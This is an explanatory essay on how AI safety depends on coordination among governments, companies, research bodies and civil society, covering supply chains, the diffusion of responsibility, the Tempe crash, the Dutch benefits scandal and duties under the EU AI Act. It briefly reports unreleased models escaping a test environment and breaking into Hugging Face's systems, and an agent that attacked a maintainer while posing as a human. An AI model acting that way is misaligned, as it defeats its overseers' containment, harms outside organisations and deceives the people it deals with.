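# Coordinating AI safety across governments, companies, research bodies and civil society

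## Why does the safety of an AI system depend on many institutions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm. Much of that work concerns the AI model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A model has effects only once somebody connects it to something. One company (the developer) trains the model, and often another builds it into a product. Suppliers provide the chips, computing power and data. A hospital, bank or government office (the deployer) uses the product, its staff act on the output, and regulators decide what all of these bodies may do. Each of them controls only some of the conditions that make the result safe or unsafe. Coordinating AI safety means getting their separate precautions to work together.

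"Sociotechnical AI system" is the usual term for a model together with the software, people, organisations and rules through which it has effects. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) defines it similarly, as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. The word "sociotechnical" comes from coal mining. As Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a mine owner after the Second World War brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners, who had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines broke up those teams. The problem was the fit between working machines and skilled miners, so the researchers treated the two as a single system in order to repair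 it.

Dobbe also observes, citing Janssen and Kuk (2016), that as AI systems grow in scale and complexity, the task of managing them safely spreads across wider networks of public, private, knowledge and societal institutions. Public institutions are government bodies such as ministries, regulators, courts and purchasing agencies. Private institutions are companies. Knowledge institutions are universities, research institutes and testing bodies. Societal institutions are civil society groups, unions, the press and organisations of the people a system affects. The categories can overlap. Healthwatch England, for example, speaks for patients but exists by statute.

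Dobbe notes this effect of growth but does not explain it. Part of the reason is the nature of safety.

### Safety and reliability

Dobbe writes from the perspective of system safety, a branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex, software-controlled systems such as aircraft. The first lesson from its best-known figure, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and an engineer can test that on the part alone. Safety depends on how all the parts behave together in a particular setting.

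*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses facial recognition as an example of a reliable part in an unsafe system. The more accurately it identifies people, the more useful it is to someone who wants to persecute a particular group. Some would call this misuse, because the example requires a malicious user. But the label matters little to the person identified, and greater accuracy would not protect them.

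AI weather forecasts used in aviation are sometimes wrong, and the errors can cost money, but flights stay safe because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. The organisations responsible for these safeguards may have had no part in building the forecasting model.

Leveson defines a hazard as a state of a system that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. The designer can rule out some of these states but doesn't control many of the conditions, such as how staff are trained or whether citizens can appeal against a decision. Preventing a loss therefore depends partly on whoever controls those conditions. For this reason, Dobbe wants hazard analysis to cover the surrounding institutions as well as the machine, as parts of what Leveson calls a safety control structure (the arrangement of bodies that set limits on a system).

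Dobbe discusses a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature. Autopilot could not recognise a truck crossing the car's path, and its design let the driver stop paying attention to the road for long stretches. Tesla's first statement heavily emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged. It took a second institution, the National Transportation Safety Board (the US public body that investigates such accidents), to fault the design for permitting the inattention, though the Board also acknowledged errors by both drivers.

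### How growth adds institutions

Growth adds institutions most obviously through specialisation. The AI supply chain is the linked set of suppliers that provide the chips, cloud computing, data, models, tools and applications behind a working system. Much of this chain can be seen from a hospital. For *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, Bruce (2026) asked five health system leaders in September 2026 about a new link between OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, whose software holds the electronic records of many hospitals' patients. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects public deals that show the upstream part of the chain.

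It starts with chip companies: TSMC in Taiwan manufactures processors that Nvidia designs. Cloud companies fill data centres with such chips and rent out the computing power, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed itself to buying a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI has also relied on Scale AI, a data company, to produce and label training data. OpenAI trains the model and sells the health product, and Epic's software connects it to the record. The hospital then decides which staff may use it and for what. A clinician reads the output and acts on it, and the patient, who chose none of these suppliers, lives with the result. (Public records of deals do not reveal which data centre or which chips handle a given patient's record.)

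The patient can come to harm even if every one of those firms does its job well. Suppose the model abbreviates a drug's name in a way that passes its developer's tests, and the record software expands the abbreviation into the name of a different drug. Both products meet their own specifications. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of risk, which arises when several suppliers' technologies interact and may not appear until somebody uses them together. Suppliers also tend to keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

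Growth also means that one model serves many purposes. A general-purpose model is one that other firms can build into many different products, and it can have a very large number of descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and arranges them as family trees that branch from a few base models into adapted versions. Models that stay on their developers' servers spread through resale. In Cen and colleagues' data, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses them through a licence with Microsoft. OpenAI cannot test its models for the purposes of customers' customers it has no contact with.

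The model's instructions also change between the developer and the hospital. Most products send the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, that these can significantly alter the model's behaviour, and that each organisation sees only what it added. The developer therefore tests the model's safety under different instructions from the ones it receives in the hospital.

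There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on the developer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, though critical of that approach, reports the argument that a safeguard added during training or release can reduce risks in all downstream uses, and that the developer can most efficiently stop outputs that are harmful in any setting. This argument is right but limited. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous wherever they appear, but the danger of a suggested dose of medicine depends on the patient, and the developer lacks the facts to judge such cases.

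Software can also become too complex for anyone working on it to understand. Code has hardly any of the physical limits that steel and concrete impose on engineers, so programmers keep adding functions and often patch problems with more code. System safety engineers call this the curse of flexibility. In a passage that Dobbe quotes, Leveson traces nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the preceding twenty years to "requirements flaws, not coding errors", meaning that the code ran as written but its specification was wrong or incomplete. Outsourcing makes such flaws more likely because it puts extra steps between the programmers and the people who know the setting where the software will be used.

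General-purpose models are an extreme case, since their developers build them before anyone has settled what they are for. Dobbe's 2025 brief concludes that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, narrower models, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That label goes further than the brief's argument supports, because by the logic of the weather example, an opaque and fallible model could also be part of a safe system if something around it catches the errors. The curse of flexibility does establish that those checks have to come from people who understand the setting, few of whom work for the developer.

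AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using other software, can involve organisations that never agreed to take part. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents from 18 publishers about the incident. OpenAI was responsible for containing the models and Hugging Face for keeping intruders out, so the safety of OpenAI's test came to depend in part on another company's security. Agents that start other agents make this worse. *No One to Blame* (2026), a conceptual framework rather than a measurement, argues that a chain of such agents can grow faster than any single participant can trace it.

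The last mechanism concerns knowledge. A developer can find many faults by testing, but much of the harm comes to light in places the developer never visits. AI scribes, which record medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes, are a well-documented case. Supply Ontario, a public purchasing agency in the Canadian province, evaluated these products, and the province approved 20 vendors, the radio station CJME reported. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026), a special report by the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined that evaluation. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 scribes had fabricated information and suggested steps, such as blood tests, that nobody had mentioned, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

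The tests used simulated conversations, so the figures are counts of faulty products, not injured patients. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). This safeguard depends on how closely busy doctors read notes that are meant to save them time, which neither the vendors nor tests with simulated conversations can establish.

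Other organisations have gained the same kind of knowledge in other ways. In England, Healthwatch found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that 27 of these scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device. In the United States, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, began taking reports of AI errors from healthcare providers, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

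When people harmed by a system have no way to report its errors to those who can fix them, the harm can grow very large. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, and many of them fell into heavy debt and lost their homes. The country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that a system for classifying people by risk had played a part. Dobbe argues that the system had no safeguards and no model of what its errors did to the families. The families knew what those errors did, but they had no way to feed that knowledge back into the system.

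### What maps of the supply chain have found

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave an early account of the private part of such a network, identifying four features: interdependent organisations share the production, deployment and use of AI; the set of organisations and the flow of data between them keep changing; large providers operate across many markets and at several stages of production and distribution; and the chains are consolidating around a few of those providers. They concluded that typically no single actor has overall control, and that many participants know little about organisations even one or two steps away. They connected this with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people or organisations contributed.

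Their paper argues from the technology and business of cloud services and does not try to measure the network. One of its examples is also out of date. In 2023, OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, and customers could buy its commercial services only there. Newer data from Cen and colleagues show OpenAI's models on Google's cloud too, and include an April 2026 press report that the Microsoft partnership is no longer exclusive. The relationship between two of the largest companies in the chain had therefore changed within about three years.

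The 2026 mapping is far larger. Cen and colleagues began with 36 model providers and searched Google for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted every case the pages described of one organisation supplying, funding, owning, regulating or working with another. The mapping runs to October 2026 and covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing names that appear fewer than three times. When the researchers checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right on every point they checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that they could no longer check.

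Concentration measures how unevenly the companies share ties with one another, counting only established ties. The last column below gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the network | Companies | Top tenth's share of ties | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83 |
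| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |

The network includes 3,677 companies, but its ties are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly across only 51, or across 18 in computing and hardware. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. When organisations are ranked by how far upstream they sit as suppliers, chip and infrastructure firms are at the top, with TSMC first. Large buyers are at the bottom, including US federal agencies and the US military, so governments are customers in this network as well as bodies that may also regulate AI companies.

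Every search behind these numbers started from one of 36 names, so those firms were bound to appear near the centre, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. Private deals are missing, and about 80% of the ties, counted month by month, rest on a single document. The measure counts relationships, not money, and Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. Companies also far outnumber every other kind of organisation in the data, so it covers private institutions well but has much less on the other three kinds.

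The safer reading is that the network is highly concentrated and growing, because the trend in concentration is less clear than its level. Cen and colleagues report that concentration is rising even as the number of organisations grows, and the top tenth's share has drifted upwards since the end of 2023. But by their account the equivalent number of equal companies has also roughly risen, which indicates less concentration. Both measures can rise if many small firms with one or two ties join at the edge while a somewhat larger group grows at the centre.

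### Do large integrated firms reduce the number of hands?

Coordination may be getting easier if a few firms dominate the AI supply chain. A company that owns the data centres, trains the model and sells the finished product has fewer outsiders to coordinate with. It can trace a fault from the user's screen back to the training data without asking anyone's permission, and correct it everywhere at once. According to Cobbe and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have some of the means to do this, because they own much of the infrastructure for both producing and distributing their systems and can use data from customers' applications to refine their models.

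Integration reduces the number of organisations in the supply chain, mostly upstream, but it has not gone as far as the size of these firms suggests. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that providers often used outside companies to have data cleaned and labelled by low-paid workers in poorer countries, because the commercial advantages of extending the chain across borders could outweigh those of doing the work in-house. They also saw large cloud firms starting to sell access to other companies' models, which is a step away from integration. Later data include similar cases. Google, which has its own cloud and models, used Scale AI to help prepare training data. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 and has a $10 billion contract for computing with Google's cloud.

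Elon Musk's companies come closest to bringing every part of AI production under a single owner, but a chip supplier and a state government are still involved. The AI developer xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which gave one company computing power, a model and a channel to the public. xAI's Colossus supercomputer, however, ran on 100,000 processors from Nvidia, which is also an investor in xAI. In August 2026, xAI was reported to have agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove its temporary turbines by July 2027.

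Integration changes very little downstream. A hospital that buys its chips, cloud, model and application from one company still has to decide who uses the product and for what. Its doctors still have to check the notes, and the auditor and the patients' organisation still learn things that the vendor does not. A few firms control the inputs, but the uses, and the knowledge of what goes wrong in them, are spread over thousands of organisations.

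A weakness in one AI service can spread to every application that relies on it. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service that performs poorly on some groups of people. The larger the provider, the more applications inherit the weakness. A downstream customer may notice nothing until the product behaves oddly, and may then be unable to tell which company in the chain caused the problem or what to do about it.

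## Who is responsible when many institutions contribute to one harm?

A firm that cannot tell which of its suppliers caused a fault has a practical problem. People injured by the fault also need to know who should answer for it, who should pay, and who will stop it from happening again.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where people usually respond to the problem by assigning responsibility by rank or blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both approaches distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and how freely they acted.

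Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies this to large organisations. Ordinarily, an act counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. But organisations can nearly always find somebody else to do the same job, so an employee can truthfully say that someone else would have done it. If that excuses one employee, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it had no substitute been available. Ignorance excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, the executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake. Someone who claims to have had no choice usually had only bad options, and is still responsible for choosing among them.

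These tests rule out many excuses, but Thompson concedes that the harm can still far exceed the sum of the individual faults. The philosopher Philip Pettit went further, describing a "problem of no hands" in which a group is responsible although none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and result mainly from the method of analysis.

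### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. An institution makes a causal contribution if something it did or failed to do helped cause the harm. It deserves moral blame if it was also at fault, usually because it knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted differently. It has legal liability if the law can make it pay compensation or a penalty. It has a duty to prevent if its job is to guard against such harm in future, whoever caused the last one.

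An institution may contribute to a harm, deserve blame for it, be legally liable for it, or have a duty to prevent the next one, and often some of these are true without the others. A data supplier may pass on an error that no reasonable check would have found, and so contribute to a harm without deserving blame. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, a manufacturer may have to pay even though it was careful. A software company may deserve blame but escape liability through its terms of service. A new regulator may have a duty to prevent the next accident even though it did not exist at the time of the last one.

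Ordinary people partly make these distinctions too. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in fictional cases involving generative AI. The jurors judged whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to do so, and then divided the fault in percentages. Their answers predicted which parties would receive more of the fault, but predicted the size of each share poorly. Among parties judged to have caused harm unintentionally, those with more of the obligation and capacity received at least as much fault as those with less in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When jurors gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by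 chance.

### Four barriers to accountability in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software and added three more barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed each barrier.

The first barrier to assigning responsibility is the number of people involved, known as the problem of many hands. Different teams often choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it in use, and a harmful bias can enter at any of these stages and grow at the next. Developers also build on models that other companies have trained, and since many people worked on those models too, the same problem arises there.

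Nissenbaum's second barrier is the "bug". Programmers had come to treat errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody was to blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because statistical models make some errors even when they work as intended. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, the developer can say that some misses were always expected.

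People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. In the cancer example, the developer might point out that the model's overall error rate is within its guaranteed limit, even though someone decided to accept that limit. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies assert strong property rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. Some also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

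These barriers depend partly on what people are willing to accept. Cooper and colleagues note that many computer scientists treated discriminatory outputs as faults that developers ought to correct, when they could have dismissed them as bugs or as an inherent property of machine learning. Expectations have changed, but a technical research programme does not determine who compensates the people already harmed.

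### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, Rappler reported. About 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent and then suppressed hard braking. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic braking,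 but Uber confirmed that it had disabled this because the two systems were incompatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA.

That left the operator, who told investigators that she had been monitoring the driving system's interface and had not used her phones before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Investigators later established that she had been watching a video. Fortune (2019) also reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, while General Motors' Cruise used two. The Uber unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

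The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing causes, and traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

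The operator knew her job was to supervise an unfinished system, and she could have watched the road. Uber knew much more. It had designed the software, disabled the Volvo's braking and decided how many people sat in the car, and it could have changed any of these. It later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it indicates that Uber could have made a technical fix.

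Arizona had allowed the tests and could have attached conditions to them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, could have required companies to submit safety assessments, but left them voluntary. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended this requirement after the crash, and NHTSA acknowledged the recommendation in its reply (2020).

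The legal consequences did not match what each party knew and controlled. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Arizona's transport department had a duty to prevent such accidents, and the NTSB faulted its oversight, but the department faced no comparable penalty.

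### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system that failed. That person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Dobbe, citing Elish, warns that requirements for human oversight can put frontline operators in that position. He also cites another of Leveson's lessons, that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs.

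The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone. The operator was at fault in an ordinary way, and nothing about the software forced her to look at a phone. However, a company that asks one person to watch a machine that seldom needs help should expect that person's attention to drift. By Thompson's test, Uber did not need to foresee that she would watch a video, only that some lapse of this kind was likely. She and Uber can both be at fault, and the case resembles a crumple zone because of the difference between their penalties.

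The mock jury experiment shows how blame can move in this direction. Nguyen and colleagues first asked jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. They then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. One juror first gave 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the deployer and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the same juror lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

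If the deployer should absorb all of its system's fault, too much blame shifted to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). If each remaining party's share should instead grow in proportion, too much shifted in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of bias, because shares can grow in proportion without any prejudice against victims or users. The judgements also came from individuals reading short scenarios online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with.

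Blame also depends on who appears in the story. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who asked an AI system for money, which the system got by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI a blame score of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. In another experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the AI scored 47 and the user 87. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause than before, but they did not lower their rating of the AI. An account of an accident that mentions only the operator and the machine may therefore make the operator look more responsible than a fuller account would.

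### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which paid the childcare benefit, falsely accused people of fraud. Dobbe reports that its algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The authority held the files, chose the risk criteria and demanded the money back. It could have checked individual cases before ruining a family, and by 2017 it had good reason to, because the National Ombudsman had reported on its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

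Dobbe describes several government organisations using linked public data registers to make decisions about the same households. One office's mistaken entry can then become another office's evidence. The bodies that maintain and share the data can correct entries and restrict their use, but they may not see what a wrong entry does to a family.

The legislature had passed a strict benefits law. As the authority and the courts interpreted it, parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs could be required to repay the entire allowance. Parliament could have amended the law. The highest administrative court could have required proportionate repayments, but the court upheld the strict interpretation until October 2019. Dutch courts could stop a fraud detection scheme. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a separate government system that profiled people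 by their risk of fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

The families were the first to know that the accusations were false, but they had the least power to change anything. They could appeal, but for years the court that made the final decision accepted the rule that was ruining them.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the next month. Thompson warns that officials can "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, and the resignation came close to that, because Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. The inquiry was still useful because it named all three institutions, when each could have blamed another. The tax authority was applying the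 law, the courts were interpreting it, and the legislature had left its application to them.

### How developers place responsibility elsewhere

People who build AI systems often assign responsibility for harm to others long before anything goes wrong. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open source projects to study modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Most of the engineers acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that someone else in the supply chain was responsible for preventing it.

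The engineers' excuses varied with their position in the supply chain. One engineer far from any final product compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. In the middle of the chain, an engineer who built translation demonstrations said he was not fully responsible for the open source framework he used, and left "final responsibility" for the results with the client. Near the end, a technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, because he could then "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

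Modularity makes it easy to ignore possible harms, and company procedures reinforced this. One participant said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, and some teams handed their ethics paperwork to contractors. Yet engineers could still intervene when they wanted to. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection program into one that identifies people. Another kept delaying a project to track garment workers' movements until the client gave up.

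The study had only 27 participants, 26 of them men. It recorded what engineers believed, but not how often those beliefs led to harm. Still, its findings match other work. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already found that developers passed the main responsibility to users, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, where poor records make it hard to find where a failure occurred or who can repair it.

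The most direct extension is *No One to Blame*, which combines a literature review with interviews with 27 AI professionals, including lawyers. It concludes that the barriers strengthen one another. For instance, a longer chain makes a system harder to understand, and each boundary between organisations gives people another chance to shift blame. The interviews also revealed a gap that the reviewed literature had missed, which is that some practitioners did not know about, or had no contact with, the ethical and professional standards that apply to their work.

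*No One to Blame* also argues that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open source AI agent. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. It presented itself online as a human, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. The example is a good one, but the conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the paper's framework allows that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. One such change would be a rule that every agent of this kind must carry a traceable link to its operator.

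### Does shared responsibility dissolve responsibility?

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists diffusion of responsibility first. In this type of risk, many people build a technology and no one is uniquely accountable for the harm it does. They can still all be accountable, because one party's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The NTSB, for example, could fault the operator, Uber and Arizona together. But sharing responsibility does weaken the incentive to act, since each institution can hope that another will take on the work and expense.

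Thompson proposes assigning duties before the next failure. After a failure, an organisation should separate individual errors from defects in its structure, then appoint named people to monitor that structure and get it changed. If they neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people contributed to it. These overseers have to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson also thinks that preventing future failures requires examining past ones honestly, and he criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to judge individuals. However, fear of blame can discourage people from reporting mistakes.

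This works best inside one organisation, where somebody has the authority to appoint the overseers. An AI supply chain has no common management, so overseers have to be appointed through contracts or statutes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible. These criteria can point to different parties. In the hospital example, the developer has the most control over the model, but the hospital knows the most about the patient.

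Another answer is to hold the group liable. A court can fine a company without settling whether companies are moral agents, and the company usually has more money than its employees. Thompson accepts this but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because that treats careful and careless members the same. A supply chain is a looser group than a company and has no shared funds to pay from. Joint and several liability addresses this by letting a victim recover all the compensation they are due from any one defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. The victim doesn't have to pursue every contributor, but the rule is clearly less fair to the defendant who pays. Nguyen and colleagues favour a narrow version,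 for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

Cooper and colleagues would place strict liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Victims would not need to prove fault, and the liable party would have a financial reason to make the system safer. In Tempe that party was clearly Uber. The choice is harder when prevention depends on two institutions, as when a developer has to correct a model and a hospital has to check its output. Making one of them pay the whole cost could make the other careless.

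None of these answers works if nobody can find a responsible party. For AI agents with no identifiable owner, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests developing ways to hold either the agent itself or an entity associated with it accountable. An associated person or company is the more useful target, because an agent with no assets cannot compensate anyone, and *No One to Blame* argues that punishment means nothing to a system that cannot understand or experience it.

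Where the aim is safety, the strongest case is for assigning duties in advance, because this can prevent injuries that liability could only compensate for. Liability is still necessary when institutions neglect their duties or when nobody thought to assign one. But whoever is given a duty also needs the power to carry it out. *No One to Blame* uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. Naming such a person in advance would settle who takes the blame but would not help prevent the harm.

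## How does the law divide safety duties among institutions?

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to assign duties along an AI supply chain before anything goes wrong. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. It borrows its method from product safety law, under which whoever puts a product on the market must show that it is safe for its intended purpose, and authorities can fine companies that don't. In the United States, the main new safety laws come from individual states and apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Both the EU and the United States also rely on liability law after someone is hurt.

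### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's central term is "provider", meaning the organisation that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If a hospital uses a product built on a general-purpose model, the model's developer and the firm that built the product can both be providers, and the hospital is the deployer.

The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients or screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under the laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

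Model providers have fewer duties, which apply whatever their customers use the model for. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Under *Annex XII*, this information must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, inputs and outputs, technical requirements and training data. The annex does not list test results or known failures, although the documentation for regulators must include evaluation results.

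A developer could therefore supply everything on the minimum list and keep its most worrying test results from its customers. These firms will receive what they need only if regulators hold developers to the broader duty to explain limitations, not just to the list. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares the information developers supply to a "model card", a standard summary of performance and failure modes, and is too optimistic in concluding that it will meet firms' needs.

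Developers who release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters do not have to give their users such documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

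The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how to comply with these brief articles. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form and normally answer a downstream firm's request for more information within 14 days. Those with systemic-risk models also write a safety framework covering at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

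Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign, so Meta must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. During the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine any model provider.

The provider of a high-risk system has the most duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for use. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases, an outside body carries out this assessment.

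The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that deploys a system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The staff who oversee the system must have the competence, training, authority and support to do so, so that they are not responsible in name only. If following the instructions seems dangerous, the hospital must stop using the system and tell the provider and the regulator.

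Many deployers do not realise they have their own duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act, describes a common belief that compliance "is the vendor's job". The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed assumed instead that responsibility lay with the deployers.

### When a customer becomes a provider

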